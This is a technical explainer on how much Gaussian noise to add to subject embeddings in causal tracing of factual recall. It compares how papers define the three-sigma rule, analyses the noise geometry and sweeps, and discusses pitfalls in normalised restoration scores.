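# How much noise to use in causal tracing of factual recall

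## How does causal tracing locate a fact, and why does it corrupt the subject?

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal parts of a language model matter when it completes a factual sentence. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where a model stores its facts. The experimenter takes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and corrupts the model's representation of the subject, "The Space Needle", usually with random noise, so that the model becomes less likely to answer "Seattle". The experimenter then restores internal states to their undamaged values, one at a time, to see which of them bring "Seattle" back. Since 2022, the usual noise has had a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings, written as a noise multiplier of k = 3.

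### The parts of the model

GPT-2 XL, the model in which Meng and colleagues did most of their tracing, has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The Space Needle prompt becomes seven tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, downtown. Each token in the vocabulary has its own embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training, and GPT-2 adds to it a second list that encodes the token's position in the text.

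From then on the model keeps one running vector per token. Researchers call it the residual stream, because each layer adds to it and never overwrites it. A layer makes two additions:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the output of the attention block and $m$ is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block). Attention moves information between tokens, but only forwards, so "downtown" can draw on "Space" but not the other way round. The MLP processes each token's vector separately. The model predicts the next word from the last token's vector alone, so attention must at some point move anything the prompt reveals about the subject from the subject tokens to "downtown". Causal tracing is largely an attempt to find that information before and after attention moves it.

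Before each block, the model also applies layer normalisation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that this operation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Doubling the whole vector therefore doesn't change the block's input, but changing its direction changes the input a lot. When the added noise is large enough, it determines most of that direction.

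After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the last token's vector into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials.

### Three runs on one prompt

Arora's (2023) tutorial notebook, *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, works through the Space Needle prompt in GPT-2 XL and gives numbers that illustrate what each run does.

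The clean run is an ordinary pass through the model. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.976 and the next most likely token, the first piece of "Bellevue", 0.003. The experimenter saves the state at every token and layer from this pass, a total of 336 vectors for seven tokens and 48 layers.

The corrupted run uses the same prompt, but the experimenter adds a vector of random normal numbers to the embedding of each subject token (The, Space, Need, le) before the first layer, which is called Gaussian noising. The other three tokens keep their normal embeddings, and the model computes everything else as usual. With one draw of noise at the conventional scale, the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.026. It now ranks third, behind "Los" at 0.033 and "San" at 0.032, with Toronto, Chicago and Houston close behind. Nearly all of these are city names or the beginnings of them. Because the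 word "downtown" is intact, the model still has the information it needs to predict a city, but not enough to pick the right one.

The difference between the two runs is the total effect, where $o$ is the correct answer:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

In Arora's example it is 0.976 − 0.026 = 0.950.

The restored run repeats the corrupted run, noise included, with one change. At a chosen token and layer the experimenter overwrites the damaged state with the one saved from the clean run, and every later computation proceeds from there without further interference. The restoration effect, which Meng and colleagues call the indirect effect, is the amount of the answer that returns:

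$$\text{restoration effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Doing this for all 336 states gives a map of the model. The values for one token across the layers form a restoration curve.

Restoring the final state of "downtown" brings back the whole answer, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone. The curve for the last subject token, "le", peaks in the middle layers, probably because of what its state contains at each depth and how many layers remain to use it. Restoring the embedding of "le" repairs only one of the four subject tokens, and the other three still feed it noise. In a middle layer, the clean state of "le" already contains what earlier layers gathered from "The Space Need", so restoring it supplies much more. Near the top, restoring it is too late because "downtown" has already drawn on the damaged version, and few layers remain in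 which attention could fetch the corrected one.

### Why the method needs a damaged baseline

To measure what a state contributes, the experimenter needs a run in which the answer is missing, and states to copy into it from a run in which the answer is present. Copying a clean state into a clean run changes nothing, since the state is already there. Looking at which states are active doesn't help either, because all of them are. Meng and colleagues describe the corruption rule as a way to create an input that lacks some of the information the prediction requires.

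Meng and colleagues corrupt the subject because they treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). Noise on the subject removes what singles out Seattle but leaves the relation readable, so a state that restores "Seattle" probably carries information about the Space Needle, not just the expectation that a city comes next. When they also corrupted the token after the subject, the effects shrank somewhat, but the last subject token still stood out. This is decent evidence that the result doesn't depend on the noise ending exactly where the name ends.

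The noise also has to lower the probability of the correct answer enough that restoring a state can raise it noticeably. If the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" only from 0.976 to 0.95, restoring a state could recover no more than about 0.026, and differences between layers would be hard to see.

An experimenter can also do the reverse, copying damaged states into a clean run to find the ones that break the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two experiments are not symmetric. Restoring a clean state tests whether that state is *sufficient* to bring the answer back, whereas breaking a state tests whether it is *necessary*. Suppose a model needs two components, A and B, together. Restoring either one alone does nothing, because the other is still damaged. A low point on the restoration curve is therefore weak evidence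 that a layer is irrelevant.

A peak at layer 15 means that by then the state holds enough to recover the answer. It does not mean that the recall happened at layer 15, because a clean state from that layer carries the results of clean computation in all the layers below it.

Heimersheim and Nanda would drop the name "causal tracing" because some researchers use it only for the Gaussian-noise version and others use it for any experiment that restores clean states in a corrupted run. The broad sense is more convenient when the kind of corruption is in question.

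### Probability, logit difference and restoring several layers at once

Meng and colleagues measured effects in probability, which is easy to interpret, but the same change in a logit can change the probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to the logit of the correct answer, with all other logits unchanged, raises a probability of 1% to about 7% and a probability of 30% to about 76%. The same internal contribution can therefore look small or large depending on the answer's probability in the corrupted run, which depends partly on the amount of noise.

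The main alternative is the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so the probabilities printed in Arora's example, with "San" as the wrong answer, imply a logit difference of about 6.6 in the clean run and −0.2 in the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most, because each layer's addition to the residual stream translates roughly into an addition to the logit difference. However, the logit difference also rises when a restored state only lowers the wrong answer's logit. Zhang and Nanda (2023) also point out in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that Gaussian noise doesn't turn the prompt into a question with a different answer, so the experimenter has to supply the wrong answer from elsewhere.

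Zhang and Nanda normalise the logit difference (LD) by the size of the damage:

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{restored}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means that restoration had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean preference. In the Space Needle example, a restored run with a logit difference of 3.2 would score 0.5. Normalising lets us compare curves from weak and strong noise on one scale, but the score becomes unstable when the noise has little effect, because the denominator approaches zero. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which traced how an analyst's presentation in the prompt affects a model's numerical estimate, had this problem with a similar ratio and had to clip extreme values at both ends.

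Window restoration means restoring the outputs of several adjacent layers at one token in the same run. Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs ten layers at a time, from four below the plotted layer to five above it, because restoring a single layer's output had a negligible effect.

### The original GPT-2 XL result

For their main experiment, Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 facts for which GPT-2 XL's continuation of the prompt names the correct object before any other capitalised word. The mean probability of the correct answer in the clean run was 27.0%, so the 97.6% for the Space Needle is unusually high. Noise at k = 3, with ten draws per prompt, lowered the mean to 8.47%. They report the total effect as 18.6 percentage points.

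Restoring the full residual-stream state at the last subject token had its largest effect at layer 15, where a single restored vector accounted for 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect. Meng and colleagues call this region the early site. The late site is the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, where a strong effect is expected. Restoring MLP outputs in windows of ten layers had a peak effect of 6.6 points at the last subject token, while restoring attention outputs the same way reached only 1.6 points there.

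The 6.6 figure comes from restoring ten layers together. Zhang and Nanda later restored MLP layers one at a time in the same model and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. Restoring the ten-layer window gave a peak 1.59 times as high as that sum, and the single-layer curve had only a weak peak.

Meng and colleagues also tested the MLPs' role by restoring a clean state at the subject token while freezing that token's later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Clean states from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such change. This suggests that the answer depends on how middle-layer MLPs change the subject's vector. Meng and colleagues hypothesize that these MLPs look up stored facts about the subject, which attention then copies to the last token.

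The paper's main text reports that restoring full states at layer 15 raises the average score by 8.7 points, but the figures in its appendix give a gain of about 6.5 points, from 8.47% when corrupted to 15.0% when restored. The appendix also gives 15.0% for the MLP windows centred on layer 17, which matches their reported gain of 6.6 points. The MLP score may have been copied into the sentence about full states by mistake, but the paper doesn't include enough detail to confirm this. The early site appears with either full-state figure, though a peak of 6.5 points would be about a third of the total effect.

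The average also hides differences between facts. When Meng and colleagues took the best layer for each fact, the mean score at the last subject token reached 19.5%, about 11 points above the corrupted run, so individual facts peak at different layers. In a few cases, the decisive states are not at the last subject token. For the fact that Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered in Tokyo, they are at "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly matters.

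Later studies applied causal tracing to other models and mostly kept the same noise level. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho et al., 2025) used a noise multiplier of k = 3 across 17 models. It found the early MLP pattern in GPT and LLaMA models, but early attention layers had the larger effect in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also used k = 3 and found an early and a late site in all four models it tested. Gradient attribution and MLP knockout identified the same early region. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) used the same multiplier but measured effects by logit difference.

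Claims that one architecture recalls facts through MLPs and another through attention rest on the shape of these restoration curves, so it matters what else could affect that shape. A noise scale of k = 2 or k = 5 might put the peak at a different height or layer. The curve might also depend on using noise at all. The experimenter could instead swap the Space Needle for another landmark whose name has the same number of tokens, and Zhang and Nanda found a much weaker peak in GPT-2 XL with this kind of swap.

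## How large is noise of three standard deviations?

### The rule in the original paper

Meng and colleagues draw a separate random number from a normal distribution with mean zero for each coordinate of each subject token's embedding. GPT-2 XL's embeddings have 1,600 coordinates, so one sample of noise for the four tokens of "The Space Needle" consists of 6,400 independent numbers.

The paper's main text writes the noise distribution as $\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0; \nu)$, and a footnote sets ν to three times the empirical standard deviation of the embeddings. An appendix gives $\nu = 3\sigma_t$, where $\sigma_t$ (σ from here on) is the standard deviation of token embeddings "as sampled over a body of text", which it doesn't name. The appendix also describes the noise as a spherical Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction. So σ is a single number for the whole model, and all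 1,600 coordinates receive noise of the same scale, regardless of how much each normally varies.

The 3σ in the second slot of $\mathcal{N}$ is almost certainly a standard deviation, although statisticians usually put the variance, the square of the standard deviation, there. Arora's replication in GPT-2 XL describes it as a standard deviation, and its code multiplies standard normal numbers by 0.1346, which puts σ at about 0.045. If 0.1346 were a variance, the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.367, or 8.2 times that of the embeddings.

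Treating 3σ as the variance also doesn't work as a general rule. If a second model had the same embeddings multiplied by ten, its σ would be ten times as large, but the standard deviation of the noise would be only √10, or about 3.2, times as large. The noise would therefore do much less damage in the second model.

### How later papers restate it

Papers that cite the three-sigma rule don't all use the same σ. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare Gaussian noising with their own method for removing the subject. They describe the noise as $\mathcal{N}(0, 9\Sigma)$, where Σ is a diagonal matrix with a separate variance for each coordinate and the 9 is 3 squared. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, trace judgements of whether a statement is plausible and take the standard deviation from the embeddings of the subject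 tokens. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) repeats the Space Needle example in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and takes σ from the entries of the embedding matrix.

| Source | Embeddings that set σ | One σ or one per coordinate | Noise as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Tokens sampled from a body of text | One | N(0; ν), ν = 3σ |
| Li and Janson | Tokens sampled from the training distribution | One per coordinate | N(0, 9Σ) |
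| Gupta and colleagues | Subject tokens | One | N(0, v), v = 3 standard deviations |
| *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* | Subject tokens, once per model | One | N(0, ν²), ν = 3σ |
| *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* | The embedding matrix | One | N(0, σ²I), σ = 3.0 standard deviations |
| *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* | The embedding matrix | One | N(0, (3σ)²I) |

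In most of these papers, σ is the spread of the embeddings, but in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* it is the spread of the noise. Using that paper's σ in another paper's "3σ" would give k = 9.

The choice of tokens affects σ if embeddings differ in size. A sample of text includes "the" every time it occurs, while the embedding matrix includes it once, alongside thousands of rare tokens. Subject tokens are mostly pieces of names. If the three samples gave values of σ that differed by 10%, k = 3 in one paper would be the same amount of noise as k = 3.3 in another. That is probably harmless, but none of these papers reports the comparison. The papers that measure subject tokens say that they follow Meng and colleagues' procedure, so they may be describing what the original code does rather than changing it. Replicators can check this in the causal-tracing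 notebook of Meng and colleagues' repository, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*.

Gupta and colleagues' wording could also mean that σ is measured separately on each prompt's subject. That would keep the ratio of noise to embedding steady across prompts. With one σ for the whole model, noise does relatively more damage to subjects whose token embeddings have small norms.

Li and Janson's version, which scales the noise to each coordinate's own standard deviation, makes a larger difference. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1 across tokens and another has 0.01, pooling them gives a σ of about 0.071, so spherical noise at k = 3 has a standard deviation of 0.21 in both. That is 2.1 times the normal spread of the first coordinate and 21 times that of the second. Li and Janson's formula would add noise of 0.3 to the first and 0.03 to the second, three times the normal spread in each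 case. Spherical noise therefore adds large values to coordinates that vary little in normal text.

A constant offset in one coordinate can also increase a pooled σ. If one coordinate is 0.5 for every token while the others stay near zero, it has no variance, so the per-coordinate formula adds no noise to it. A standard deviation taken over all the coordinates at once is larger because of the 0.5, and it sets the noise for every coordinate, including the constant one.

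### Why the absolute number doesn't carry over

For two larger models by the research group EleutherAI, Meng and colleagues give the noise as a plain number, chosen "to match embedding magnitudes". They used ν = 0.025 in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and ν = 0.03 in GPT-NeoX (20 billion). They don't say in the appendix that these round figures equal 3σ exactly. If they do, σ is about 0.008 in GPT-J and 0.010 in GPT-NeoX, compared with 0.045 in GPT-2 XL.

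So GPT-2 XL gets more than five times as much noise as GPT-J in absolute terms, even though the treatment is nominally the same. Using 0.135 in GPT-J would mean a noise multiplier of about 16. Using 0.025 in GPT-2 XL would mean a multiplier of only 0.56, weaker than the k = 1 that Meng and colleagues found too weak to be useful.

The models can differ this much because almost nothing in the architecture fixes the scale of the embeddings. Each block normalises its input, so if we doubled every embedding and everything the layers add to the residual stream, the normalised inputs would stay the same. Two models can therefore do the same computation with vectors of very different sizes. The effect of the noise depends on its size relative to the embeddings, so a reader can't interpret a reported noise level of 0.1 without also knowing σ.

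### What the noise does to an embedding

Assume an idealised embedding $x$ with $d$ independent coordinates, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Its squared length is a sum of $d$ squares that average σ² each, so its length is close to σ√d. The noise $\epsilon$ has standard deviation kσ in each coordinate, so its length is close to kσ√d, about k times that of the embedding. In GPT-2 XL, √d is 40, which gives an embedding of length 1.8 and, at k = 3, a noise vector of length 5.4.

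Two random vectors in a space with this many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, is typically within a few multiples of 1/√d = 0.025 of zero. So we can treat the embedding and the noise as the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, with the noised embedding as the long side:

$$\|x+\epsilon\| \approx \|x\|\sqrt{1+k^2}, \qquad \cos(x,\, x+\epsilon) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}$$

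| Noise multiplier k | Length of noised embedding (clean = 1) | Cosine with clean embedding | Angle from clean embedding | Clean embedding's share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 45° | 50% |
| 2 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 63° | 20% |
| 3 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 72° | 10% |
| 5 | 5.10 | 0.20 | 79° | 4% |

At the conventional setting of three standard deviations, the original embedding accounts for a tenth of the squared length of the vector that enters the first layer, and noise accounts for the rest. About 40% of the coordinates have changed sign, compared with the 50% expected if the signs carried no information. About a third of the coordinates lie outside ±3σ, a range that contains 99.7% of the coordinates in a clean embedding.

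The angle grows more slowly as k increases. Raising k from 1 to 2 turns the vector by another 18°, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 7°, because the angle can't go much beyond 90°. Layer normalisation removes a vector's length and keeps its direction, so the first block's input probably changes less between k = 3 and k = 5 than you would expect from the increase in k.

The vector's length still matters in later layers. Each block normalises its input, so its output doesn't grow in proportion to the input's length. The layers therefore add outputs of roughly ordinary size to a vector that is 3.2 times too long at k = 3 and 5.1 times too long at k = 5. Each addition turns the vector less than it normally would, so the noise dominates its direction for more layers. This is one way stronger noise could affect deeper parts of the restoration curve even though the increase barely affects the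 first layer.

By the same geometry, the length of a noise vector in 1,600 dimensions varies by less than 2% from one draw to the next, so no draw is unusually strong or weak for a given token. The draws do differ in direction, and a particular direction may happen to push the model towards Los Angeles rather than San Francisco. Meng and colleagues average over ten draws per prompt, which reduces this effect. *Trust, but Don't Verify* also averages over ten draws, whereas Arora's notebook uses a single draw from a fixed random seed, and *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* draws the noise once and holds it fixed. A single draw is fine for illustrating the method on one prompt, but some of the bumps in the resulting curve could come from the seed.

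Actual tokens depart from the table because their embeddings vary in length. If a token's clean vector is $r$ times the idealised length, its effective noise multiplier is $k/r$. At $k = 3$, for example, a token with an embedding half the idealised length has an effective multiplier of 6. In GPT-2, causal tracing adds the noise to the sum of the token and position vectors. When the position vector makes this sum longer, the noised state points closer to the clean one than the table predicts, but the extra similarity reflects the token's position rather than its identity.

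### Does the noise erase the subject?

For idealised embeddings, a vector that is 90% noise is still enough to identify the token it came from, by a wide margin. The estimate that follows is this report's own calculation, not a published result.

Suppose that a decoder knows the clean embedding of every token in the vocabulary and receives one noised embedding. Its best strategy is to pick the token with the nearest clean embedding. Consider the true token and one rival. Their embeddings are independent random vectors, so the distance between them is about σ√(2d), and the decoder picks the rival only if the noise carries the vector past the midpoint, σ√(2d)/2 away. Only the part of the noise that points along the line between the two tokens matters for this, and that part is a single normal number with standard deviation kσ. Measured in noise standard deviations, the midpoint lies at

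$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2d}/2}{k\sigma} = \frac{\sqrt{2d}}{2k}$$

For d = 1,600 and k = 3, the midpoint is 9.4 noise standard deviations away. A normal variable exceeds 9.4 standard deviations about twice in $10^{21}$ tries, so even with some 50,000 rivals in the vocabulary the decoder would essentially never fail. At k = 5 the midpoint is 5.7 noise standard deviations away, and the decoder would make an error on fewer than one token in 2,000. It would start to fail regularly between k = 6 and k = 7. If 3σ were a variance, k would be 8.2, and we would expect about a dozen wrong tokens to lie closer than the right one. Whether the noise preserves a token's identity therefore depends on how the notation is read.

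The decoder succeeds because it adds up weak evidence from all 1,600 coordinates. The model can't do this so easily, because its attention heads and MLP neurons respond to particular directions that were useful in training, rather than comparing the input with a list of clean embeddings. For example, a direction that distinguishes landmarks from other things might account for 1% of an embedding's squared length. After normalisation (ignoring the learned scale and shift), the clean embedding would have a component of 4 along that direction, against a background of about ±1 for unrelated tokens. At k = 3, this signal shrinks to 1.3 while the background stays about the same. A neuron that fires reliably at 4 will mostly miss a signal of 1.3, and later layers that depend on the neuron will then receive the wrong input.

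So the noise makes the subject hard for the model to read, but it doesn't remove the subject from the input. Li and Janson similarly class Gaussian noising as a partial ablation, since the damaged value still depends on the original one. The model therefore still has some information about the Space Needle in the corrupted run. Some of its parts, particularly any that read strong directions in the embedding, may be using a faint version of the right subject.

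Real token embeddings come in clusters. The embeddings of two city names, or of the same word with and without a capital letter, are closer together than random vectors. If two embeddings have a cosine of $c$, the distance between them is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-c}$. At k = 3, a cosine of 0.5 moves the midpoint between them from 9.4 to 6.7 noise standard deviations away, and the decoder still almost never confuses the two. A cosine of 0.9 moves it to 3.0, and the decoder confuses the pair about once in 700 draws. Frequent mistakes would require very similar tokens, or many fairly similar ones. A component that all embeddings share has the same effect as a high $c$, because it lengthens every vector without helping to distinguish them.

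Real embeddings also vary much more in some directions than in others. For a fixed σ, this doesn't change the average distance between two tokens, but it makes the distances less uniform. If the variation were spread equally over only 50 of the 1,600 directions, the squared distance between two tokens would typically differ from its average by about 20%, rather than by 3.5%. Some pairs would then be much closer than the formula assumes, and 9.4 would be too high for them. Anyone who has the embedding matrix can check this directly by adding noise to each subject token and counting how often the nearest clean embedding is still the original.

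Noises of equal length can do very different amounts of damage, so k alone doesn't determine how much of the subject the model loses. Meng and colleagues tried two other kinds of noise in their appendix. One drew each coordinate uniformly from the range ±3σ, which has a standard deviation of 3σ/√3, or 1.7σ, and so corresponds to k = 1.7 and a cosine of 0.5. The other drew the noise from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the token embeddings. This matched noise is about as long as an embedding, so in the idealised geometry it should behave like spherical noise at k = 1. But it damaged recall enough for tracing, whereas spherical noise at k = 1 had very little effect. The likely reason is that matched noise is strongest in the directions in which tokens differ, which are presumably the ones the model uses, while much of the length of spherical noise lies in other directions.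 The shared mean may also contribute.

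## How strong must the noise be to damage recall?

At k = 0 the corrupted run is the same as the clean run, so the total effect is zero. As k rises, the model loses information about the subject and the correct answer's score falls, until it depends only on the rest of the prompt. Few published measurements show the curve between these extremes, and most come from an appendix to the original paper and a four-point sweep in a 2026 paper. Experiments that add noise elsewhere in a model help explain the curve's shape.

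### The checks in the original paper

Meng and colleagues describe the total effect at k = 1 in GPT-2 XL as very small but give no figure. They also tested uniform noise within ±3σ and Gaussian noise with the mean and covariance of real embeddings, and both had smaller effects than spherical noise at k = 3.

Uniform noise within ±3σ has a standard deviation of only 1.73σ, so it should act much like Gaussian noise at k = 1.73. Its flat shape probably matters very little, because a direction that the model uses usually combines many coordinates, and a sum of many independent random numbers is close to normal even when each number is uniform. To match Gaussian noise at k = 3, the range would have to be about ±5.2σ.

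The comparison assumes that 3σ in the Gaussian rule is the standard deviation of the noise. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), the follow-up from Meng's group, states this explicitly for its own tracing in GPT-J.

### A sweep from k = 1 to k = 4

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* reports results from the corrupted run at four noise scales in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of 128 small networks, called experts, and each token passes through eight of them. The table gives the drop in logit difference between the true answer and a chosen wrong one, averaged over 128 facts. The last two columns are calculated from these drops.

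| Noise multiplier k | Mean drop in logit difference | Increase over the previous k | Share of the drop at k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 21% |
| 2 | 4.91 | 3.65 | 82% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 0.79 | 95% |
| 4 | 6.00 | 0.31 | 100% |

More than half of the damage occurs between k = 1 and k = 2. By k = 3 the curve has nearly flattened, which is a good reason to use the conventional k = 3, at least in this model. A 10% error in σ would change the drop by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 at k = 3, but by about 0.5 at k = 1.5 if the curve is nearly straight between the measured points. Uniform noise at k = 1.73 would fall on the steep part of the curve and cause a drop about two thirds as large as at k = 3, consistent with Meng and colleagues' results in GPT-2 XL.

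The sweep uses only one draw of noise per fact. It also includes only facts for which noise at the conventional k = 3 had already lowered the logit difference by at least 0.5. A random sample of facts that the model knows would probably show a smaller average drop.

The two models may also differ at k = 1. If the correct answer has a probability of 27%, the GPT-2 XL average, and its logit falls by 1.26 while the other logits stay the same, its probability drops to 9.5%, which is not a very small effect. Either k = 1 damages recall less in GPT-2 XL than in Qwen3, or part of Qwen3's drop comes from a rise in the wrong answer's logit, which also lowers the logit difference.

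Differences of this kind are a reason to run the sweep separately for each model, as Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) did in *Too Late to Recall*. The paper studies why models that take images as input recall facts less well than the text models inside them. They corrupted the tokens that identify the entity (words for the text model, image tokens for the vision model) at every whole multiplier from 1 to 10. They used KL divergence to measure the damage, meaning how far the corrupted run's next-token probabilities moved from the clean run's.

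KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so the experimenter doesn't need to pick a wrong answer. But it also rises when the noise breaks something unrelated to the fact. In the Space Needle example, the fall of "Seattle" from 0.976 to 0.026 alone guarantees a KL divergence of at least 3.4 (using natural logarithms). A much higher value would mean that the corrupted run also gives substantial probability to tokens that had almost none in the clean run.

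### Why the damage comes suddenly

Language models tend to absorb small disturbances to their internal states but respond sharply to larger ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured this in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They took the residual-stream vector of one token at an early layer, rotated it by a chosen angle towards some direction without changing its length, and recorded how far the state near the top of the model moved. For small angles it barely moved, and they call this flat stretch an activation plateau.

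Earlier work found that plateaus become more pronounced when more layers lie between the disturbance and the measurement. Causal tracing adds noise to the embeddings, below every layer, so the model has the most layers in which to absorb it.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes the same behaviour in terms of regions and boundaries. Its experiments moved the state after the first layer step by step from one prompt's value to another's. The output changed little within a region and a lot at the boundary, and the path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training. If the same holds for noise on the subject, total effect should rise more steeply with k in larger models, so a small change in the noise could take it from almost zero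 to large.

A possible cause is that the model's layers pull disturbed states back towards normal ones. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes this and reports that real activations sit in distinct attracting basins, unlike artificial activations with a similar distribution. If so, weak noise would leave the subject's state inside its basin, and stronger noise would push it out.

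The direction of the disturbance matters as well as its size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that sensitivity, by one measure, differed by up to about 70 times between the most and least responsive directions. In Gemma-2-9B, directions built from a meaningful contrast, such as prompts about "he" against prompts about "she", disturbed the model more than random directions did at the same angle. This supports the idea that covariance-matched noise does more damage than spherical noise of the same length because of the directions it favours. The evidence is indirect because these experiments changed one token's state, while causal tracing damages several embeddings at once.

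Jerge and Evans (2026), in *NoisyCoconut*, measured a complete curve of accuracy against noise strength, though for a different kind of noise. Their method feeds a model's last hidden state back in as its next input, so that the model reasons for several steps without writing words, and adds noise to that state to produce varied answers. They set the length of the noise to between 0 and 50 times the hidden state's length. In five models, accuracy stayed fairly stable at low noise, fell steeply, and levelled off near random guessing. A sigmoid curve fitted each model's results with an R² of at least 0.94.

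The horizontal axis of that curve is comparable to k, because the ratio of noise length to embedding length is roughly k in the idealised geometry. But the ratio at which the curve bends does not carry over to causal tracing, because Jerge and Evans added noise to a state that had already passed through the model and held the whole question, and they scored answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They found accuracy within 2 to 5% of normal at a ratio of 0.2, which is far below any noise level used in causal tracing.

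*Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) also tested a range of noise levels in wordless reasoning steps, on a scale that does not convert into k. GPT-2's accuracy stayed near 42% up to a setting of 0.5, then fell to 39% at 1 and 18% at 2. When the noise started at a later step, accuracy at 2 was still 32%. A LLaMA model lost 2 percentage points at a setting of 2 and 10.5 at a setting of 4. In both models, accuracy changed little at low noise levels, but the level at which it began to fall depended on the model and on the step where the noise started.

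Accuracy makes any threshold look sharper than it is, since an answer counts as right until another becomes more likely. Probability has the same effect for facts about which the model is confident. If the logit of "Seattle" fell by 1.26 in the Space Needle prompt, with the others unchanged, its probability would go from 0.976 to 0.92. A fall of 4.91 would take it to 0.23. Confident facts will therefore seem to need more noise than uncertain ones when measured by probability, even if the noise affects both equally inside the model. Logit difference doesn't flatten out in this way, so the Qwen3 sweep is the better evidence that the threshold is real.

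### Above k = 3

Noise on the subject doesn't change the relation words. As the noise gets stronger, the correct answer's score should therefore level off above zero, at the score it would get from "is in downtown" with no particular landmark named. In the Space Needle example at k = 3, "Seattle" was already one of several cities with a probability of about 3%, so stronger noise could lower that probability only slightly.

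Other relations have a higher floor. Some of the facts in these experiments concern a person's native language, and a model that knew nothing about the person could still give "French" a fair probability, since there are only a few common answers. The 8.47% that remained in GPT-2 XL could be an average of such floors, or it could include some facts that kept most of their probability despite the noise. The average at one noise scale isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but a second average at k = 5 could be. If the mean stayed near 8.5%, most facts had already reached their floors.

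The Qwen3 sweep stops at k = 4, where the drop was still growing, though slowly. It is reasonable to expect the drop to level off at higher k, both because its growth was slow and because the noise had already turned the embedding most of the way towards a right angle to its original direction at k = 3, but a sweep of four points doesn't establish this.

Very strong noise could also push the score below the floor. The last token still attends to the subject tokens, and if their vectors are long and strange enough, the model may stop predicting a city at all. The corrupted run would then have lost the relation as well as the subject. The probability of "Seattle" would barely change, because it was already close to zero, but KL divergence would keep rising. Accuracy fell to near random in Jerge and Evans's experiment because their noise hits the state that holds the entire question. In causal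 tracing, a fall that far would suggest that the noise is doing more than hiding the subject.

### Dividing by a small gap

Too little noise also makes the normalised score unstable. The score divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so a few facts with tiny gaps are enough to distort an average.

If noise lowers the logit differences of three facts by 5, 4 and 0.1, and restoring a certain state raises them by 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, the normalised scores (the rise divided by the gap) are 0.2, 0.2 and 3.0, with a mean of 1.13. The mean makes it look as if the state more than restores the answer, but it restores only a fifth of the gap for the two facts that the noise substantially damaged. If the noise had slightly helped the third fact, making its gap −0.1, its score would be −3.0 and the mean would be −0.87.

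Averaging over more facts doesn't reliably fix this, because each additional fact may also have a gap near zero. An increase of 0.3 can occur even when there was almost no damage to repair, because the clean state enters a run in which the other subject tokens are still noisy, and that mismatch alone can change the answer.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* clipped scores below the 5th percentile or above the 95th to those limits. In a group of 100 prompts, this changes about five scores at each end. Clipping limits the worst outliers, but it doesn't distinguish a score inflated by a tiny gap from one that is high because restoration pushed the answer past its clean value, which the paper allows for. If ten of the 100 prompts had tiny gaps and all their scores were too high, clipping would leave about half of those scores unchanged.

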